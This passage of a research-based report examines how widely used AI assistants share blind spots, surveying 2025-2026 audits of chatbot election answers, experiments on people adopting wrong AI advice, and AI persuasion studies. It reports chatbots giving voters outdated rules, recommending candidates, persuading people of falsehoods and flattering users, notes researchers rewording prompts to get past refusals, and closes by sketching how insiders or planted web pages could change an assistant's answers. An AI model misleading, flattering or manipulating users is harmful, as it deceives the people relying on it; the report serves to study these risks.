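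Other recent theoretical models differ on how bad the outcome must be. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026), people can do a task themselves, use AI or not work at all. The AI gets worse as its own output fills its training data, and society can end up worse off than before AI existed. The outcome depends on how strong people's reasons were to do the task without AI and on how badly the AI degrades. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that AI can also slow cultural progress, because progress depends on a few people in each generation surpassing the best of the last, which happens less often when everyone performs alike.

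*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises a more hopeful result from Collins and colleagues, who simulated a population that can learn from an AI. They found Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying fails to make a population better off because copiers stop tracking a changing world. The paradox disappeared when people who had copied a wrong answer went back and learned for themselves. This remedy works only if people discover that the answer was wrong, which is hardest when the error is an omission.

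### Expression and reasoning

Sourati and colleagues review research on whether AI also narrows how people write and think. In one experiment, Indian participants used AI suggestions while writing about subjects such as food, and their essays became more like those of Americans, with fewer details specific to their region. In another, people who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas and developed them further than people working without it, but their ideas varied less in meaning. The review also reports that writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers.

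This evidence concerns what people produce, which can lose style without losing knowledge. Two essays on Indian cooking can sound alike and still teach different things. However, regional details of the kind that were lost would count towards epistemic diversity.

The evidence that chatbots narrow how people reason is weaker. Sourati and colleagues worry that if models always present reasoning as a sequence of explicit steps, people may come to see that as the only correct way to think. They illustrate what could be lost with a study in which Menominee children in the United States often grouped animals by habitat and by how the animals depend on each other, whereas European-American children tended to use biological categories. But the study didn't test whether AI erodes such differences.

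The review also cites an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the experiment was small and short, and because neuroscientists dispute whether weaker connectivity means impaired thinking. Sourati and colleagues note a lack of studies that follow people over time, which would be needed to show a lasting change.

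### Retrieval, multiplicity and their costs

Retrieval is the best-supported remedy, but it depends on what is on the web. *RAG Collapse* (2026) finds in simulations that a model's responses narrow when the documents it retrieves contain its own earlier answers. A filter for AI-written text would not fully solve this, because a journalist could ask ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then write an article about its list himself. According to the paper, writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem without AI, though more slowly because writing takes them more effort.

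The legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry proposes "multiplicity" as a principle for regulating AI, under which systems should show users that other answers and narratives exist, or at least alert them to this. Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025) gives her example of asking ChatGPT for important people of the nineteenth century, which produced plausible but predictable names such as Lincoln, Darwin and Queen Victoria. She suggests letting users raise a model's "temperature" (the randomness of its word choice) or notifying them that other answers are possible. She also wants many different AI systems on the market, so that people can get a second opinion, and better public understanding of why models favour popular answers.

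The summary doesn't discuss costs, which differ a great deal between these measures. A notice costs almost nothing, but people may stop reading one that appears under every answer. Raising the temperature is cheap for the company but can make answers incoherent, as it did with Wu and colleagues' book reviews. On factual questions, the less likely words it produces may also be wrong. Sourati and colleagues report that raising the temperature is not enough to restore the lost variety.

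Chatbots can give more varied answers when requests name specific regions than when they ask for diversity in general. Peterson asked older models what human well-being depends on according to philosophers, and measured the variety of thinkers and traditions they named. For GPT-3.5, the effective number was about 77 when the question was asked plainly, only 19 when it referred to "diverse philosophers", and about 790 when it was asked separately for each of 34 regions of the world. Much of that variety came from the list of regions, which someone had to draw up first. Users can't ask about a tradition they don't know exists, so the chatbot's company would have to supply the list and decide what belongs on it.

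Generating several answers takes more computing, and reading them takes more time. That may be worthwhile for a question about human well-being, but for a question about a drug's dose, alternatives could do harm by making a settled matter look open. An assistant would have to judge which questions have several good answers. If it wrongly treats a question as settled, the reader still won't learn what its single answer leaves out.

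Adding more systems to the market would be the most expensive measure, because leading models cost so much to develop, and it would add variety only if the new models differed from the old ones. Smaller models trained on local text might differ more and cost less, but their developers would have to attract users who could get more accurate answers to most questions elsewhere. *Narrowing the Horizon* argues that uniform answers are not a problem in themselves but become one when a few widely used systems distribute knowledge. On that view, a local model with few users could still be useful if journalists, teachers and librarians consulted it for what the large models leave out.

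## What chatbots told voters in 2025 and 2026

Elections are a good test of what assistants get wrong or leave out, because election offices publish the correct deadlines and rules, and several research teams have asked several products the same questions. Most of those products could search the web, so the tests help show whether assistants still fail on the same questions when they can look things up. Exams taken without internet access can't show this.

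### Two Dutch parties

Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority gave voter profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. It compared the chatbots' recommendations with the results of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two online voting aids that match a user's opinions to the parties' positions. The authority's press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. If all four received the same number of profiles, the other three would have averaged about 48%.

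Whether 56% is too high depends on which voters the profiles described. The two parties won about 39% of the vote in the previous election, in 2023, so if the profiles mirrored the electorate, the chatbots should have put one of them first about that often. If the profiles covered every party equally, the two should have come first in at most 20% of cases, since the authority named ten parties in its results. If most of the profiles described voters on the far right or the green left, 56% could be correct.

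According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), chatbots almost never named four parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK), even when a voter's positions perfectly matched the party's. This finding is stronger because it doesn't depend on the mix of profiles.

This also looks like a shared failure. If the four chatbots together almost never put the CDA first, none of them can have done so often, and a voter who leaned towards the CDA and tried all four would probably not have seen it at the top of any list. The 56% is weaker evidence of a shared failure because it combines two parties with opposite programmes. One chatbot could have recommended the PVV and another GroenLinks-PvdA to the same voter, and both answers would count towards the 56%.

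### Old law, same wrong answer

The best evidence on shared errors comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 20 questions about each of ten US states to six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. They asked each question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available. Fifteen of the 20 were questions that ordinary voters ask. A language model flagged possible mistakes in the answers to these, and seven analysts then checked them against official sources.

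When asked whether Pennsylvania voters are told about a mistake on their mail ballot, every model answered, in at least one of the two languages, that officials could reject a ballot merely because the date on its envelope was wrong or missing. A court had ruled in 2025 that they could not. On an Arizona question, every model except Gemini gave voters five business days after the election to fix a problem with their signature, but the law for 2026 allowed five calendar days. The election was on Tuesday 3 November, so the models' answer put the deadline at 10 November instead of 8 November. In Minnesota, the models often cited an old rule about who may witness an absentee ballot, which the state had changed in 2024.

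Like the answer about the museum's opening hours, each of these answers had once been correct. Searching the web did not prevent the errors. Some could do more harm than others. A Pennsylvania voter who believed the old rule might only have dated the envelope more carefully, while the Arizona voter could have lost their vote.

A second opinion might still have exposed some of these mistakes. On the questions that the models handled worst, including these three, seven to nine of the 12 answers were outdated or wrong. At least three of the answers about Pennsylvania therefore avoided the error. Since all six models made it in one language or the other, at least three made it in only one. Asking the same assistant again in Spanish could have helped as much as asking a different one.

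Earlier models also shared failures. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), Angwin, Nelson and Palta had journalists, AI experts and election officials test five models. One question was whether a Texas voter could wear a "MAGA hat", a hat with Donald Trump's campaign slogan, to the polls. State law forbids it, but none of the five models pointed this out, according to VOA's *AI Chatbots Provide False Information About November Elections* (2024).

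De la Fuente and her co-authors also infer causes from the spread of scores. In Arizona, the best model gave accurate and complete answers 70% of the time, and the worst was 23 percentage points behind. They attribute this narrow gap to a lack of easily found, up-to-date information. In Ohio and North Carolina, the gaps were 53 and 60 points, which they attribute to differences in the models' ability. But two models with similar scores may fail on different questions, so a narrow gap does not show a common cause. The signature deadline was only one of Arizona's 15 questions. Unless the models brought it up in other answers, it can explain at most 7 points of each model's shortfall of 30 or more.

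### What the assistants left out

In English, 71% of the answers to voters' ordinary questions were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Most of the rest were correct but omitted something the voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot without identification.

In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete, and omissions accounted for nearly two thirds of the difference from English. On whether people can vote by mail in a particular state, 77% of answers were complete and correct in English and 42% in Spanish. All six models did worse in Spanish, but GPT-5.5 lost 7 points, while Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini each lost more than 20. Spanish speakers could therefore reduce this shared weakness considerably by choosing the right model.

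Assistants can omit information that they give when asked about it directly, as their answers about a Utah voting rule show. The state asks people who vote by mail to write four digits of an identification number on their ballot, but in 2026 officials still counted a ballot without the digits if the signature matched. Of the 12 answers to a question about this rule, 10 mentioned the signature check. Voters who have not heard of the digits, however, have no reason to ask that question. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. At least two of the six models therefore never gave the full rule in reply to a broader question.

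States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found the same kind of failure in ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026 none did, although the second round covered three states instead of six, so the questions may have been easier. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time and Google did so 44.4% of the time. Everyone they named was a real candidate. In Arizona, where at least nine people were running, both products left someone out every time. A voter could have made a fuller list by using both if they left out different people, but States United counted how many lists were incomplete, not the names missing from them.

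### Mistakes that belonged to one product

In October 2026, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. According to an NPR report, KJZZ's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

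IFPG found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting rules, Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. The other four chatbots averaged about 7%, assuming all seven answered the same number of questions. Across all subjects, Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. For instance, when IFPG asked about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

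This is encouraging for anyone who checks one assistant against another. The other five products together made one clear error for every three that Claude and Copilot made, so they can't have repeated most of those two products' mistakes. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's technology. If Copilot still relied mainly on OpenAI's models in October, the difference between its error rate of one in four and ChatGPT's of one in ten must come largely from the search tools and instructions that Microsoft adds. A Microsoft spokesperson told NPR that the company had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them.

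When asked who was winning a race, all seven products commonly cited betting sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, whose odds reflect wagers and can be manipulated.

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, found a clearer difference between types of question. Its study of eight models found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers, and more errors about voting logistics than about candidates, according to an AFP report in Arab News. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as Pennsylvania's deadline for requesting a mail ballot, which was a week too late. Claude confused Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent. Google replied that it was focused on helping voters find reliable information, and Anthropic did not respond to AFP.

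Some errors in the ISD study came wholly or mostly from one model. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for the election. DeepSeek treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in three. A voter who compared one of these answers with another assistant's would probably have seen a conflict.

All the products were fairly good at rejecting well-known conspiracy theories. The Brennan Center, a nonpartisan law and policy institute, found that leading chatbots refused to endorse such theories even when researchers kept pressing them. Yet 32.5% of the answers in its study contained a factual error and 34.7% had citation problems, according to Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). In the ISD study, the models refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims put to them in English, but only Grok refuted one about "ballot harvesting" (collecting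 other people's ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues think that models do well against claims that journalists have already debunked at length. If so, the assistants share strengths and weaknesses because they all depend on what people have published. They can fail to catch a false story that is too new for fact-checkers to have covered, as NewsGuard found with three Google and Microsoft products.

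### Asking for a candidate

Shortly before the midterms, Yale University researchers studied about 2,500 adults in 35 states who used a chatbot at least once a week. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports that 36% of them asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok to help them choose a Senate candidate. When people didn't share their own views, only Grok recommended a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. When they did, ChatGPT recommended one in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

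Sharing one's views therefore made a large difference with every product. NPR's own test had similar results. All five chatbots at first declined to say whom to vote for. After two or three messages, including one from a "voter" in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI each listed candidates who matched the voter's politics. Gemini did not, although it often made recommendations in the Yale conversations. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an AI-written summary of a study by the campaign group Ekō, says that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all recommended candidates in Brazil, in breach of the country's electoral law.

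Chatbots shared a willingness to recommend candidates but disagreed on which ones. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and told them not to hedge. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. They agreed in fewer than 10% of races. These may be serious biases, but anyone who consulted both models would notice them at once.

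CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes a Princeton University study in which people in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that sent fixed questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Before the election, with 160 participants, ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The week after the election, with 167 participants and the questions in the past tense, it did so in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those 34 favoured Democrats.

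The gap between Princeton's 2 in 576 and Yale's 79% is probably due more to differences in the conversations than to differences in the chatbots. Princeton's participants asked a single question that mentioned one priority, such as the cost of childcare. Yale's participants wrote in their own words and could continue for several turns, so the chatbot might ask about their opinions before suggesting anyone. A test with one fixed question can miss what happens in that kind of conversation.

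### The dispute over programming interfaces

Many of these tests reached the models through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets software send thousands of questions automatically. Developers object that voters don't use the API. An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive in IFPG's test because it used the API. IFPG replied that an internal study had found Claude's answers through the API comparable to those on Claude's website. OpenAI made the same objection to Convovo's study. The objection had some merit, because the consumer versions of both ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer Convovo's question when first asked. Parikh responded that simple rewording got past the refusals and produced largely the same choices.

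De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that five of their six models answered through an API, without the instructions and filters that companies may add to their apps. Meta offers no comparable interface, so the researchers typed their questions into its chatbot by hand. That chatbot, a consumer product, was the least accurate of the six in both languages. This shows that testing the consumer product doesn't guarantee a better result, but it doesn't refute the developers, because Meta's model may simply be weaker.

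The Princeton audit found some evidence that supports the developers. Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an organisation whose official voting information OpenAI had built into the product. An API test could miss that addition. A week after the election, none of the answers cited the organisation. Anthropic also has a partnership with Democracy Works. These partnerships will probably make both companies' answers more accurate, but a mistake in the organisation's data could appear in both.

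### Why error rates cannot separate the two

The studies' headline rates vary so much partly because they count different things.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| IFPG, in KJZZ | A clear factual error, on any election question | 5.1% |
| ISD, by de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
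| Brennan Center, in Mundo Now | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
| Forum AI, in Arab News | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

An earlier Forum AI study of four chatbots gave an even higher figure. It found that 90% of answers about elections failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). But the study also counted political bias and poor choice of sources as failures, and only about 36% of the answers contained a factual error.

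Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each answer makes 20 claims, and each claim has a 97.5% chance of being right, about 40% of answers will contain at least one error. A chatbot that replied in two sentences could have a much lower share of answers with errors, even if its individual claims were no more accurate.

Even a perfectly consistent error rate would not show whether assistants fail on the same questions. Shared failures are known only where researchers reported results for particular questions: the outdated rules in Pennsylvania and Arizona, the incomplete lists of Arizona candidates, and the neglect of small Dutch parties. The opposite party preferences of Grok and GPT-6.1 Sol were specific to each model, as were most of the clear errors that IFPG found in Claude and Copilot. The published totals don't show whether the remaining failures were shared or specific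 to one model.

The totals in the ISD study don't show whether the models failed on the same questions. Of the 150 ordinary questions in English, GPT-5.5 failed to answer 16 accurately and completely, and Gemini failed on about 24. These were the two most accurate models in the study. They may have failed on entirely different questions, so that a voter who asked both would always have had at least one good answer, or Gemini may have failed on all 16 of the questions that GPT-5.5 did.

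## Whether people take over the errors, and what still corrects them

A wrong deadline harms only the voters who believe it. The election tests recorded the assistants' answers but not what people did with them. Consulting an assistant means asking it something or reading its answer. Trusting it means expecting the answer to be right, and adopting the answer means believing it or acting on it.

Surveys mostly measure whether people consult AI and trust it. In a poll of 1,220 people before the Dutch election, 10% said they were likely to ask a chatbot for voting advice and 77% said they were unlikely to, while 69% worried about other people getting incorrect political information from AI (AlgoSoc, *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI*, 2025). These figures don't show whether people adopt the wrong answers they get, so the best evidence on that comes from experiments.

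### When the answer is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems whose first intuitive answer is often wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. They consulted it more than half the time. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers over 80% of the time.

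If those two effects stayed the same size, people would gain on average from any chatbot that was right on more than 37.5% of questions. Good assistants do far better than that on most subjects, so relying on them is usually sensible. But people do worse on the questions the assistants get wrong, and if several model families share an error, their users all do worse on the same questions.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could either answer six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, or say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who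 could ask the model.

When people were not paid for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the model must have displaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 100. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared without people asking for it, much as an AI Overview does, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

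These results don't show how often AI advice causes harm in everyday use, because the advice was wrong by design and few people have much reason to defend a guess on questions like the one about a turtle. Three better models were often right on five of the six questions, so a second assistant might well have exposed the mistake on those, but all three failed on the sixth, which asked what vehicle a character drives. The loss of "I don't know" answers still matters for shared blind spots, because people who admit they don't know may go on to ask someone or open a book.

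In everyday use, it is more common for an assistant to be usually right and then make a mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two-option questions about science and logic. In the first experiment, 123 students each had five conversations with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for either the correct or the wrong answer. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation. For 24 of them, the model argued for the correct answer in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued for the wrong answer to a question they felt unsure about, and persuaded 23 of them.

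Other students had an assistant that was wrong four times in a row. They rated it unreliable (2.5 out of 7) and knew that it was often wrong, yet 61% adopted its fifth answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Unlike this one, an everyday assistant isn't instructed to argue for falsehoods, so it may argue less forcefully for a mistaken answer.

### Feedback, warnings and sources

People learn to discount a bad assistant if they find out it was wrong. Jones and colleagues report that, across their experiments, people who saw the correct answers sided with a reliably helpful assistant 67% of the time and with a reliably unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant had no advantage (38% versus 48%).

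In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants received 20 cents for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, they rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which helped. Marcoccia and colleagues tried money alone, paying or deducting 10 cents per answer. People with AI then got 14% to 17% of answers right instead of 7% to 11%, still well below the score of people without AI.

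Outside the laboratory, people get more feedback on some errors than on others. The traveller who trusted the museum's old opening hours finds the door locked, but someone with a false belief about history may never meet anything that contradicts it. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of diet or career choices come late and have many possible causes. Shared errors are likely to last longest on such subjects, because neither a second assistant nor experience exposes them.

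Companies mostly rely on warnings. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, but this requires identifying those weaknesses first.

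A warning that made people more suspicious could also lead them to reject correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which AI advice was right three quarters of the time, participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases. Changing the interface altered how often people followed the AI but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

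*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding sources to ChatGPT's answers made people less likely to rely on wrong ones, while adding explanations made them more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Inconsistencies within an explanation also made people more cautious. But sources help only if they are correct. The models that gave Pennsylvania voters an old rule could search the web, and a link to an outdated page would have seemed to confirm their answer.

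Blanchard and colleagues also note that most studies record whether people relied on an answer, but few record whether they checked it. A high adoption rate in an experiment where participants can't consult other sources may therefore overstate how often people adopt answers at home, where they can easily check elsewhere.

### Persuasion, and how long it lasts

The strongest evidence of AI's influence comes from models instructed to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In text conversations about British policy, AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and could earn cash prizes. In the fundraising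 experiment, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People barely noticed false claims. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

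This shows what a campaign or a company could do with a model, but it doesn't measure how often people absorb ordinary answers. Someone who asks when a museum opens gets a line or two, whereas these conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and the model argued for a position. The policy experiments also measured opinions, which can't be scored as correct or incorrect.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. The effect of a single false answer may fade in the same way, but a person who keeps using the same assistant could see the error again before that happens.

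Working with a confident AI may also leave people surer of their own judgement after they stop using it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues that found this effect. Immediate feedback reduced it but did not remove it.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro's finding that forecasting models make similar errors rests on a flawed measure, but he also looked for the models' influence on people outside the laboratory. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the forecasters' combined estimate from before November with the first one after 1 February 2023 to see whether it had moved towards the forecasts that language models later gave.

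The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but people and models can both move towards the truth as news arrives. Once Spiro controlled for the distance to the actual outcome, the coefficient on the distance to the models' forecast was 0.023 (p = 0.36). This means that for every 10 percentage points between the crowd's estimate and the models' forecast, the crowd moved 0.23 points towards the models. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27 points away from them to 0.73 points towards them. The upper end exceeds the 0.61 points that the crowd moved towards the actual outcome for every 10 points of distance from it, so the data can't exclude the possibility that the models influenced forecasters as much as the truth did.

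Spiro puts the study's power at 23%, which means that a study of this size would miss a real effect as large as his estimate about three times in four. He suggests that about 500 questions would be enough. Based on his standard error, however, 500 questions would give a power of a little under 50%, and reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 1,300.

The dates are a more serious problem. By February 2023 forecasters had had ChatGPT for about two months, and Spiro's comparison forecasts came from the three newer models in his first study, which nobody could have consulted at the time. Metaculus forecasters also had little to gain from copying, since their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. The study is weak evidence that skilled forecasters kept thinking independently in ChatGPT's first weeks, and almost no evidence about ordinary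 users in 2026.

In his third study, Spiro calculated how much models and people overestimated the chance of a "yes" in each of five subjects, then checked whether the human pattern of bias grew more like the models' after the launch.

| Subject | Questions before / after | Models' bias (points) | Human bias before | Human bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
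| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The correlation between the models' column and the human column was 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro concludes that models inherited human biases from their training text and did not pass new ones back. But each correlation is based on only five data points, and the change between them was not statistically significant. Excluding technology, which has only eight later questions, changes the correlations to 0.55 and 0.41, so the correlation no longer turns negative. This comparison adds very little evidence that models learned people's biases, though the idea is plausible for other reasons.

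### Who still checks

Even if readers adopt an error, institutions that work from other sources may correct it. Courts do this well when AI invents citations. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing documents with such citations, which the courts treated as a failure to verify. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, and the tribunal held the airline responsible even though another part of its website had the correct version. An invented case is easy to catch because anyone can look it up, but if every assistant leaves out a real precedent, the judge has no citation to check.

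It is harder to tell how independently journalists and encyclopedia editors work. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of American news articles. That figure doesn't measure how much independent checking reporters do, because a reporter may use a model to tidy up facts gathered by telephone, or get the facts from a chatbot and write every word themselves. Marchal and colleagues add that people now build whole encyclopedias with language models. Such an encyclopedia can't be an independent check on the model that wrote it, and may be a poor check on other models.

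Assistants can also weaken the sources that check them, because people who get an answer from an assistant may not visit those sources. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025) that human page views had fallen about 8% from the same months of 2024, which he attributed to AI answers and social media. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because Google may show them mainly for questions that a sentence can settle. News sites lost about a third of their visits from Google search in the year to November 2025, according to the analytics company Chartbeat. Losing visits threatens the supply of new Wikipedia editors and the advertising income that pays reporters, but these figures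 do not show that Wikipedia or newspapers check less carefully than before.

Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists may drift towards the questions and methods that AI tools handle well, and may mistake the tools' output for a neutral view when it reflects particular people's choices. Researchers could then publish more but understand less, without noticing what they had stopped studying.

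Later evidence supports part of this. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics under study shrank by about 5%. Much of that AI was older machine learning rather than chatbots, and scientists with plenty of data may be more likely both to use AI and to crowd into the same topics. The analysis also can't show whether anyone understood less.

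Peer review is one way science catches errors, and models now do some of it. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on AI reviewers and finds that they tend to be too lenient and are weak at judging what is new. If a scientist drafts a paper with one model and a referee assesses it with another, a mistake that both models make could get through review.

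Teachers, like referees, can correct an error only if they know enough to recognise it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable AI answers remove much of the reason to understand a subject, as good advice does in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. The argument is philosophical and has no measurements behind it, but if it is right, a better assistant might also leave fewer people able to find its remaining mistakes.

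### Assistants that correct people

Assistants also correct false beliefs that people already hold. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. Shaw and Nave's 25-point gain from correct advice also suggests that assistants can reduce errors. A society that relies on a good assistant instead of rumours could easily end up with fewer false beliefs overall.

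But the same ability can also persuade people of falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to drop them. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave a model an advantage only when people were already confident of their answer. Whether an assistant corrects or misleads people therefore depends heavily on what the model has learned and what its developer tells it to do, and it cannot correct an error that it shares with the person asking.

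People don't always pick up a model's correct knowledge either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their usual sources. The result is disappointing for medicine, but it also suggests that people don't simply absorb whatever a model contains.

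### Two towns

Suppose the residents of two towns use the same assistant, and both councils have just cut the time for objecting to a building application from four weeks to two. The assistant learned the old rule, so it tells everyone who asks in either town that they have four weeks.

One town has a weekly newspaper. A reporter attends the council meeting and puts the change on the front page, where even people who would never have thought to ask about it see it. A resident who got "four weeks" from the assistant now has two conflicting answers, so she phones the council. The dated article also stays online, where assistants that search the web begin to find it. Soon they give the right answer even to people who don't read the paper.

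In the other town, the council publishes the new rule deep in the minutes of its meeting. Residents discover it one at a time, when the council rejects their objections as late. Each assumes he misread something, and if he asks a second assistant, it also tells him he has four weeks to object. The residents discover the error only if enough of them discuss what happened or one of them hires a lawyer.

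The newspaper helped because its reporter got the rule from the meeting. If he had asked the assistant how long people have to object, the front page would have repeated the error. The newspaper also needs readers, and some of them now get its news from an assistant that found the article. If the newspaper closes because it has too few readers, the assistant may keep giving the right answer only until the council next changes the rule.

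## How one change or one false source can reach many users at once

The residents of the two towns missed their deadline because the assistant had learned an old rule, and nobody intended this blind spot. But people can also deliberately change what an assistant tells its users. The developer can retrain the model, an employee can edit its written instructions, and an outsider can publish a page for its search tool to find.

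Both problems get worse as more people rely on fewer assistants. Each blind spot misleads more people. Seizing control of an assistant also becomes more worthwhile, because editing its instructions takes the same effort whether a thousand people read its answers or a billion.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter people

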